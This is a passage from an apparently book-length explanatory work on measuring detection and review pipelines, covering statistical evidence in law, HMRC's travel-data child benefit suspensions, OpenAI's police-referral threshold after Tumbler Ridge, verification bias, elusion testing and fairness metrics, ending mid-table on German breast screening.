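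Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the case lacks individualised evidence, meaning evidence with the right causal connection to what this man did. A witness who saw him climb the fence would testify because he climbed it, but the attendance figures have no such connection to what he did.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) put the point in terms of *sensitivity*, in a philosophical sense unrelated to a test's sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. Enoch and his co-authors argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. If attendance figures alone can make a spectator liable, paying for a seat does not protect him, so the law gives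 him no reason to pay.

Others, including Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan in a qualified defence of "legal probabilism" (2019), hold that standards of proof are about probability. Our reluctance persists at probabilities higher than 50.1%, although on this view that low figure, or suspicion of an organiser who brings no better evidence, might seem to explain it. In Charles Nesson's 1979 example, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict one on that basis.

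A probabilist can answer that eyewitnesses are often less than 96% reliable. A court that convicts on their word but not on more reliable statistics will punish more innocent people for the same number of convictions. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether only error rates matter, or whether an innocent person also has a right not to be condemned because of what the people around him did.

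Only some detector results count as individualised evidence in this dispute. A classifier that reads a person's messages responds to what that person wrote, so its flag is individualised evidence, although it may be very weak. The base rate in the person's neighbourhood is not individualised evidence. A pretrial score isn't either, but for a different reason, which is that future violence cannot have caused the old arrests that make up the score. An organisation can usually satisfy both camps because, unlike Cohen's organiser, it can look further into a case. It can require a high PPV together with some evidence that would have been different if the person were innocent.

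### When a single result is enough

A flag may trigger action without another test if the probability that it is correct is already above Pauker and Kassirer's upper threshold, where further testing would do more harm than good. An organisation needs to have measured the PPV on its own cases to know this. A single flag may also be enough when the action does little harm and is easy to reverse. An email provider moves messages to the spam folder based on one classifier because the recipient can retrieve them. Blocking a single chatbot reply is only a small inconvenience to the user, even if most blocks are mistaken.

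Urgency can justify acting first and checking afterwards. A bank that sees a suspicious transfer may hold it for an hour while it contacts the customer, since stolen money is hard to recover. The hold is a temporary action based on one result, and the customer's answer is the next test.

Organisations also constantly let a single result settle a case when they clear someone. In the running example, the detector leaves 989,911 cases unflagged, and nobody looks at them again, although ten are real. Testing them all a second time would take far more work than finding at most ten real cases would justify.

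### Legal limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must still be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Automatically stopping someone's benefit would normally fall under the article, but sending their case to a reviewer normally would not.

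Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations might try to avoid it by adding a human who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

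The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition. Under Article 14(5), users may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the technology's main uses. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

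The article requires two people but does not require them to use different kinds of evidence, so both may just compare the same photographs. Even if their errors were independent, two people as accurate as the volunteers in the face recognition experiment would both accept about 4% of the most convincing false matches.

### Child benefit and travel data

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but many who move abroad do not tell HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them with airline data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office matched claimants against its records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

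The data mostly recorded what passengers told airlines before travelling, so they included people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry looked like an emigrant.

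HMRC knew that the travel data alone could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, experienced staff first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a claimant still had a job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case without contacting the family. It opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining cases, immediately suspended the payments, and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

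For the first full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. Staff decided on the move at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC also sent claimants who had travelled to other European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The Home Office search had unintentionally grown from one year of travel to five, so HMRC questioned parents about absences from before their child was born.

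By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The latest count, which HMRC's chief executive sent to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026, covers roughly 23,700 cases closed by 27 July (Marks, 2026). About 14,400 of those families were eligible and about 9,300 were not, a PPV of 39%.

Other sources give different figures. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported 17,048 reinstated families as of December 2025, a figure HMRC later revised down. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning. The press release does not explain the difference, but its figure would fit if it excludes families whom a later PAYE check cleared.

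HMRC ran a simplified version of the dropped check in October and November, and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments as a result. This suggests that running the check before suspending payments would have spared more than a third of the 14,400 families and raised the PPV of the suspensions from 39% to about 51%. The remaining gap between that figure and the pilot's 61% has other causes, perhaps including the longer search period. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants through.

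The count of ineligible families may also be too high, because HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply. The number found ineligible jumped from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, after HMRC had been waiting for thousands of replies. Failing to reply is evidence that someone has left the country, but, as in Michigan, some eligible people may never have dealt with the letter.

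The PPV was much lower than average in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from Belfast and return through Dublin and across the land border. Of the 826 families HMRC investigated there, 744 were eligible and 82 were not, a PPV of 10%.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend a payment. But without the PAYE check, the process gave them little new evidence about where a family lived. This kind of human involvement may satisfy Article 22 without improving the PPV.

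HMRC could have kept nearly all of the savings by asking families for evidence and waiting a month before suspending payments. At 2026 rates, a month's child benefit for one child is about £117, so waiting would have cost about £1.1 million across the 9,300 ineligible claims if each was for one child. HMRC could have tried to recover some of that money, and it estimates that the whole rollout saved £60 million. Immediate suspension left 14,400 eligible families without their payments, some of them for months, although HMRC later backdated the money.

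HMRC came to the same conclusion. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to reply before suspending payments, and Beyond the Vote (2026) notes that they get a further month afterwards. It has also restored the PAYE check, added ferry and rail data and excluded Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Marks reports that the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process. That share may still change considerably, because HMRC has opened almost 4,100 enquiries and, in the first rollout, eligible families' cases mostly closed first.

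### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, carried out a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died and at least 25 were wounded.

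The detector and the reviewers both picked out the right account, so the failure, if it was one, was in the threshold for contacting the police. About a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged management to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Management decided the case did not meet the company's standard of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning.

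That standard combines a probability with a time limit. A user who will probably attack someone next year is a credible risk but not an imminent one. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. Requiring imminence limits the number of referrals, but it excludes cases in which the police would have had the most time to act.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a potential risk of imminent violence, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria. After the police named the attacker, the company also found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, so the ban had prevented less than it seemed to.

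OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured risk criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", so the change is in what staff accept as evidence that a risk is either.

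OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, figures for earlier quarters, the countries involved or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Nobody outside the company can calculate the PPV of a referral without knowing the outcomes. Estimating sensitivity would also require a count of missed cases. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which statistics the reports will include.

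It did point to two news reports as examples. In one, the FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. If that is right, investigators lacked context that could have strengthened or weakened the case against him.

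British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the police, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. One reason to report more is that a missed attack does so much harm. Suppose a mistaken referral is a thousandth as bad as a mass shooting, and a correct one has a one in ten chance of preventing it. Referring is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%, far below what most people would call a credible risk. The police can also check things that an AI company cannot, such as gun ownership and earlier emergency calls. A referral can therefore serve as the next test in the sequence, which is justified at a lower probability than a final action.

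That argument holds only if the police treat a referral as a lead and not as proof, and they can make serious mistakes with leads, as the wrongful arrests after face recognition searches showed. Sending armed officers to someone's home is also a much harsher way to check a referral than looking at an employment record. And the case for a lower threshold depends on the PPV among the referrals it would add, not on the overall PPV. Suppose 40 of 200 referrals concern real plots, and a lower threshold would add 1,800 referrals, 20 of them about real plots. The overall PPV would fall from 20% to 3%, but the PPV among the added referrals would be only 1.1%.

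Privacy is the other main objection. When users learned in 2025 that OpenAI might report them, Futurism collected responses from people who feared government surveillance and from a public defender worried about lawyers who use AI on confidential material. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist or lawyer. That standard would still allow some reporting, because California's 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But if people expect a chatbot to report violent thoughts, some who would never act on them will stop talking about them, and OpenAI will lose the chance to calm them or direct them to help.

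Some possible responses fall between a ban and a call to the police. In its April post, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they might need support. A friend or relative may know whether the user is writing a crime novel or has just bought a gun. In a case like the Brazilian one, however, the contact might be the intended victim or live with them.

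## Measuring a pipeline in operation

The right action for a case depends on the PPV, which has to be remeasured as the cases, the detector and the reviewers change. Investigating a random sample of flags measures the PPV but gives no information about the real cases that the detector missed. In the running example, investigating the 10,089 flags could not show whether the detector had missed ten real cases or ten thousand.

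Figures based only on flagged cases can therefore seem more impressive than they are. American police forces train some officers as "drug recognition experts", who examine drivers for signs of drug use. In one frequently cited study, officers examined 219 people already under arrest, and 162 of the 173 blood samples they obtained (94%) contained a drug other than alcohol. Downey, in *Fairness and Fallacy*, points out that the officers released another 18 suspects without a blood test, so the study cannot show how many drug users they missed. He also estimates that at least 86% of the suspects had taken a drug, so an officer who accused all of them without an examination would have been right almost as often.

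### Verification bias

*Verification bias* is the distortion that arises when people check mainly or only the flagged cases. If they check no others, every real case they know about is one the detector flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Checking a few unflagged cases reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary programme that scans 500 patients for cancer. Only some of the patients get a biopsy, which settles whether they have cancer.

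| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, and scales each row up to its full size. The scan then caught 67 of about 117 cancers, so its sensitivity is 57%, and the same calculation gives a specificity of 91%. In symbols,

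$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{n_+\,p_+}{n_+\,p_+ + n_-\,p_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of checked cases in each group that turn out to be real.

The assumption fails if people choose which items to check for reasons other than the test result. Moderators may open an unflagged account because a user complained about it, and real cases are much more common among such accounts than among other unflagged accounts. Scaling up from them would greatly overstate the number of missed cases. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that such selection also distorts the predictive values, so the PPV is unreliable too if reviewers choose which flags to investigate.

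The correction also becomes very unstable when the checks find only a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its checks found no missed cases. One missed case would have cut it to 70%. In their simulations of a screening study with 5,000 participants, 10% of whom had the definitive test, the corrected results were about as imprecise as those of a study with 100 participants who all had it.

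### Sampling the unflagged cases

A random sample of unflagged cases satisfies the assumption, but for a rare property it is nearly always too small. In the running example, ten real cases lie among 989,911 unflagged ones, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Finding none is still consistent with up to about 297 misses, by the rule of three. With 90 real cases among the flags, the detector's sensitivity could then be anywhere from about 23% to 100%. If the sample contains one real case, the estimate is 99 misses and a sensitivity of 48%. Showing that the sensitivity is at least 80% would take a sample of about 132,000 unflagged cases with no real ones, but a sample that large would probably contain at least one.

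Missed cases often score just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by looking there. Suppose that eight of the ten are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases. The organisation reviews 5,000 of these, chosen at random, and another 5,000 from the remaining 979,911. It would typically find four real cases in the first group and none in the second. To estimate the total, it counts each real case it finds as one divided by that case's chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

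$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

A case near the threshold had a one in two chance of selection, so it counts as two. Four such cases give an estimate of eight misses, close to the true ten. A case from the second group would count as 196. The range around the estimate depends on what the organisation can assume about low-scoring cases.

| How the organisation uses 10,000 reviews | Real cases typically found | Estimated misses | Possible sensitivity |
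| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of all unflagged cases | 0 | 0 | 23% to 100% |
| Half near the threshold, no assumption about the rest | 4 | 8 | 13% to 96% |
| Half near the threshold, real cases at least 100 times rarer among the rest | 4 | 8 | 74% to 96% |

Sampling near the threshold improves the typical estimate, but on its own it raises the worst-case number of misses. Only 5,000 reviews are left for the low-scoring cases, and finding no real cases in them is still consistent with as many as 588 misses. The range narrows only if the organisation can also justify an upper limit on how common real cases are at low scores. One way is to run the detector on known real cases and see how few score that low. This works badly if those cases are known only because the same detector flagged them.

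*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

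Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-scoring items makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, weighting by the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval nearly three times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With such extreme weights, low-scoring items hardly ever enter the sample, and a violation found among them counts as a very large number of violations in the estimate.

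Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested both methods together, dividing cases into groups and weighting by score within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that errs 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random ones. The gains varied, and on two of the six datasets weighting by score without the groups did better. The rarest errors they studied occurred in 0.44% of cases, more than 400 times the rate of misses among the unflagged cases in the running example.

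Ordinary review records are a poor substitute for a designed sample. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes a video platform that reviews the highest-scoring content first, so unreviewed videos mostly have low scores. Weighting each band of scores by its true size removes the bias if the reviewed videos in each band are typical of that band, but this method can't cover the lowest band if nobody has reviewed any videos in it.

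### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have an established procedure, the *elusion test*, for estimating what a search missed. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other's requests, which lawyers call responsive. A company with millions of emails uses search terms or a classifier to select some for human review. For the test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, known as the null set, and count the responsive ones. The law firm Sidley quotes a definition from a patent case about neck-worn fans, in which the null set includes both documents that matched no search term and documents that human reviewers rejected. Under this definition, the test measures the combined losses from both stages.

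In that case, the company Deal Genius had a null set of 590,706 documents and found two responsive ones in a sample of 2,397, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate suggests about 490 missed documents, but the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

Whether such a number is acceptable depends on how many responsive documents the review found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of electronic-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers have found 4,000 responsive documents and discarded about 100,000. Three responsive documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones imply that 60 to 810 remain in the discard pile, so the review found between 83% and 99% of all responsive documents.

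A low elusion rate by itself proves little when responsive documents are rare. In the running example, the detector's elusion rate is 0.001%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 0.01%. The customary sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of two percentage points, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the profession's "odd fixation" with that sample size. Two percentage points of Deal Genius's null set would be almost 12,000 documents. The actual margin is narrower when the elusion rate is close to zero, but a sample size chosen this way guarantees nothing about the share of responsive documents found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure that share.

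The usual calculation also treats the reviewers' earlier decisions as correct. ACEDS describes an imaginary collection in which reviewers marked 250,000 documents as responsive and 750,000 as not responsive, and left 4,000,000 unread. Suppose a sample of the unread documents suggests that 50,000 of them are responsive. The review then appears to have found 250,000 of 300,000 responsive documents, or 83%. But if reviewers were wrong about 10% of the documents they marked responsive and 5% of those they marked not responsive, the review really found 225,000 of 312,500, or 72%. A sample drawn from the whole collection, including documents already reviewed, would reveal both kinds of mistake.

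*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) defends imperfect searches. In its models and two document collections, the missed documents seldom covered a topic absent from those already found. That may reassure a court, because a second email about the same meeting adds little. The defence doesn't apply to monitoring people, because each missed abuser does separate harm.

In litigation, unlike in most monitoring, an opponent sees the results. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling in which a court called an elusion test reasonable and proportional. Any responsive documents in the sample would go to the other side, which could then ask for a further search. When a company samples its own unflagged conversations, nobody is in a position to press for a further search unless the company gives the results to an outside auditor.

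### Seeded cases and independent discoveries

An organisation can measure the whole pipeline, rather than just the reviewers, by inserting known cases before the detector runs instead of into the review queue. If the organisation in the running example inserted 200 known real cases, the detector would flag about 180, the reviewer would confirm about 162 and the third test would confirm about 146. The overall sensitivity would be about 73%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 79%, and the organisation could see which stage missed each of the other 54 cases. The result applies only to real cases that resemble the inserted ones, so the pipeline could miss a new kind of abuse entirely without any change in the measured sensitivity.

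Complaints from users reveal some of the cases that nobody thought to seed. Suppose complaints lead to 20 confirmed real cases, and the detector had already flagged 18 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 99%. Those 20 cases are more informative than 10,000 random unflagged items. Biologists use the same reasoning, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch and see what share of a second catch is already marked. If the detector's flags include 90 real cases, the estimated total is 90 × 20 / 18 = 100.

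The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to complain about a real case whether or not the detector flagged it. If crude abuse attracts both flags and complaints while subtle abuse attracts neither, the estimated sensitivity is too high. If the organisation bans flagged users before anyone can complain, the estimate is too low. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to help reviewers decide when to stop searching for relevant documents. It uses the number of relevant documents found only once or twice to estimate how many nobody has found. The method performed well in simulations.

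A fall in complaints is poor evidence that a detector has improved, because some harms produce few complaints. Dobi and colleagues note that users do not report prohibited content they were looking for, and at Pinterest the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

Later events can also expose misses. Breast-screening programmes count the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the police named her. A single discovery like this shows that the pipeline missed a case, but not how often it misses them. Tracing the case back through the records is still worthwhile, because it can show whether the case scored just below the threshold, a reviewer cleared it, or the detector never examined it.

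### When the verdicts are wrong

The final verdict on a case often comes from an ordinary reviewer, who can be wrong, but every estimate so far relies on that verdict being correct. In the running example, when the reviewer and detector share errors, the reviewer confirms 81 of the 90 real cases and about 2,000 of the 9,999 innocent ones. An organisation that counts all 2,081 confirmations as real will calculate a PPV of 21% for its detector, when the true figure is 0.9%.

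The same reviewer makes the detector's sensitivity look far too low. On randomly chosen innocent cases, the reviewer's false positive rate is 5%, so in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged cases the reviewer would report about 500 misses. Scaled up to all unflagged cases, this gives an estimate of roughly 49,500 missed cases and a sensitivity of 4%, although the detector catches 90%. Shared blind spots make sensitivity look too high. If abusers use slang that neither the detector nor the reviewer recognizes, the reviewer will clear the cases that the detector missed.

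Since most wrong verdicts on a rare property are false positives, the organisation should first recheck the cases that reviewers called real. In the sample of unflagged cases, it would then thoroughly investigate about 500 cases instead of 10,000. To estimate the share of Facebook and Instagram views that go to violating content, Meta may have two people label an item and a third settle any disagreement.

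At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling. Before the company adopts a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority verdicts of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of each day's sample. The company draws this subsample with the same weights as the full sample so that the model's measured error rates apply to the content it labels. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the model's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the prevalence suddenly jumps, the team relabels the same items and has experts check the ones that affect the estimate most before accepting that the prevalence has changed.

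Investigators cannot settle some cases, and forcing a verdict on them hides the uncertainty. HMRC did this when it counted people who did not reply as ineligible. An organisation could instead let investigators answer "undetermined" and calculate the PPV twice, once counting all the undetermined cases as true positives and once counting them all as false positives.

### Feeding verdicts back into the detector

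Many organisations retrain their detector on the reviewers' verdicts. If the organisation in the running example trained on its 2,081 confirmed cases, 96% of the cases labelled as wrongdoing would be innocent. The detector would learn to flag more cases like them, and the reviewer would confirm those too. The PPV would appear to rise because the organisation would be measuring it with the same mistaken verdicts it used for training.

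Treating every unflagged case as innocent creates a second problem, because it trains the detector on the ten cases it missed with the label "innocent". To avoid both problems, the organisation can train on verdicts from thorough investigations, include a random sample of unflagged cases, and keep a separate set of investigated cases that it never uses for training.

Reviewers also change detectors directly by adding exceptions. In computer security, a detection rule raises an alert when a log entry matches a pattern, and an analyst who receives too many false alerts can exclude a particular program or user. Suppose an exclusion in the running example removes 3,000 false positives and five true positives. The organisation will notice that the PPV rises from 0.9% to 1.2% and the workload falls by almost a third. But sensitivity also drops from 90% to 85%, and nobody reviews the five lost cases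 because they are no longer flagged.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measured how such exclusions accumulate in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Across 8,234 revisions over nine years, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 and withdrew them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after maintainers added them. When maintainers removed an exclusion, they usually did so within a year.

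One rule in the collection watches for programs that load a Windows component for handling backup copies of files. Both backup software and ransomware do this. The rule gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain and three were rewritten in a slightly different form. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folder and added a comment to tell users to replace the folder with the specific applications they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

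Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it. They also found that maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering a method of attack. This is limited evidence, because the comparison included only 71 such exclusions, and maintainers had removed eight of them.

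The study has other limits. An algorithm identified the exclusions, and one of the authors checked a sample by hand. He left more than a fifth of the sample undecided and judged 83% of the rest to be genuine. The collection is not a working security system, so the study cannot show how many exclusions were mistakes or whether attackers used them. It does show that many would be easy to exploit, because 64% of those based on file paths would apply to any program given the right name, which a user could do without special access to the computer.

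Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's proposed remedies include review dates for exclusions and a warning when an exclusion narrows the only rule for a method of attack. They would start with broad exclusions that an attacker can easily satisfy, which make up about 12% of exclusions based on file paths. An organisation can also keep running the old version of a rule without sending its alerts to analysts, and investigate a random sample of the cases that the exclusion now hides. This directly measures how often the exclusion hides a real attack.

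### What an operator should publish

An operator should publish a count for every stage of the pipeline, with an estimate of the errors at that stage, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show where the pipeline loses real cases or where it harms innocent people. The report for the running example with shared errors might look like this, with an invented number of reversals.

| Stage | Cases | Evidence about errors |
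| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened | 1,000,000 | |
| Not flagged | 989,911 | Weighted sample: 4 to 32 real cases missed |
| Flagged | 10,089 | Investigation of a random sample gives the detector's PPV |
| Cleared by the reviewer | 8,008 | Investigation of a sample estimates real cases wrongly cleared |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 2,081 | Investigation of a sample gives the PPV after review |
| Cleared by the third test | 1,988 | Investigation of a sample estimates real cases wrongly cleared |
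| Acted on | 93 | Investigation of all 93: 73 correct, PPV 78% (69% to 86%) |
| Reversed on appeal | 12 | Of 20 wrongful actions |

Counting only reversals on appeal as errors would give a PPV of 87%, which is too high because it misses the eight of the 20 innocent people who did not appeal or who lost their appeals. Those eight may not have known why the organisation acted or how to object. The operator should also publish how many people it notified, how many appealed and how long the decisions took. Fewer reversals could mean that the pipeline has improved or that appealing has become harder.

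The report should state the unit and scope of each figure. Meta counts views instead of posts because a violating post can have a million views or none. It says that its measurements cover the parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views, and exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. For common violations, it publishes a 95% range. For very rare ones, it gives only an upper limit and warns that small changes in that limit may mean nothing. An operator that finds no real cases in its sample should also report an upper limit, because a sample with no misses can be consistent with as many as 297 misses among all the items it was drawn from.

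### Differences between groups

The operator should also break the figures down by group, where it can do so lawfully. People often expect a fair detector to be equally reliable for every group, but there are two natural ways to define this. A flag could be equally likely to be right in each group, which means equal PPVs. Or the detector could make mistakes equally often, which means equal sensitivities and false positive rates. If the groups have different base rates, a detector that makes any false positives cannot satisfy both. (The only exception is a detector that catches no real cases at all.)

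The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why. Rearranged, it gives

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same sensitivity, the last two terms are the same for both, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The next table shows the running example's detector applied to two groups whose base rates differ tenfold.

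| Group | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| B, same error rates as A | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| B, same PPV as A | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 48% |

In the second row, a flagged member of group B is much more likely to be innocent than a flagged member of group A. In the third row, an innocent member of group A is ten times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. Reaching the third row also requires a better detector for group B, because raising its threshold would lower the sensitivity. The operator could equalise the PPVs by making the detector worse for group A, but this would help nobody and would mean flagging about 10% of that group's innocent members.

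The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had been rated higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

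Neither measure takes priority on mathematical grounds. An operator should publish both, along with the sensitivity and the estimated base rate for each group. If it publishes only one, it can choose the one that suits it, as each side did in the dispute over face recognition figures.

Reviewers' errors can also distort these comparisons. If reviewers wrongly confirm more flags in one group, that group's PPV and base rate will both look too high, and the operator may conclude that the extra flags were justified. The thorough investigations therefore have to include enough cases from each group. Figures for small groups may need several reporting periods of data to be reliable, as the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts showed.

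## Breast screening as a tested example

Breast-screening programmes already collect most of the figures that an operator should publish. They count the women who reach each stage, laboratories determine whether biopsied lumps are cancer, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers that screening missed. Researchers can therefore compare whole pipelines, and since 2021 they have compared pipelines with and without AI.

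### From mammogram to biopsy

In the German programme, each woman has two X-ray images (mammograms) taken of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further imaging, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. About a quarter of the women recalled then have a biopsy. The two readers thus apply an any-positive rule, and the later stages can only clear women the readers have flagged.

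*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women through these stages at 12 German sites. The study, called PRAIM, compared examinations in which at least one of the two radiologists used AI support with examinations in which neither did. The table gives the study's adjusted rates per 1,000 women screened. The PPVs in the first two rows are calculated from those rates.

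| Stage | Women, with AI | Women, without AI | PPV, with AI | PPV, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screened | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| Discussed at consensus | 112.7 | 111.1 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
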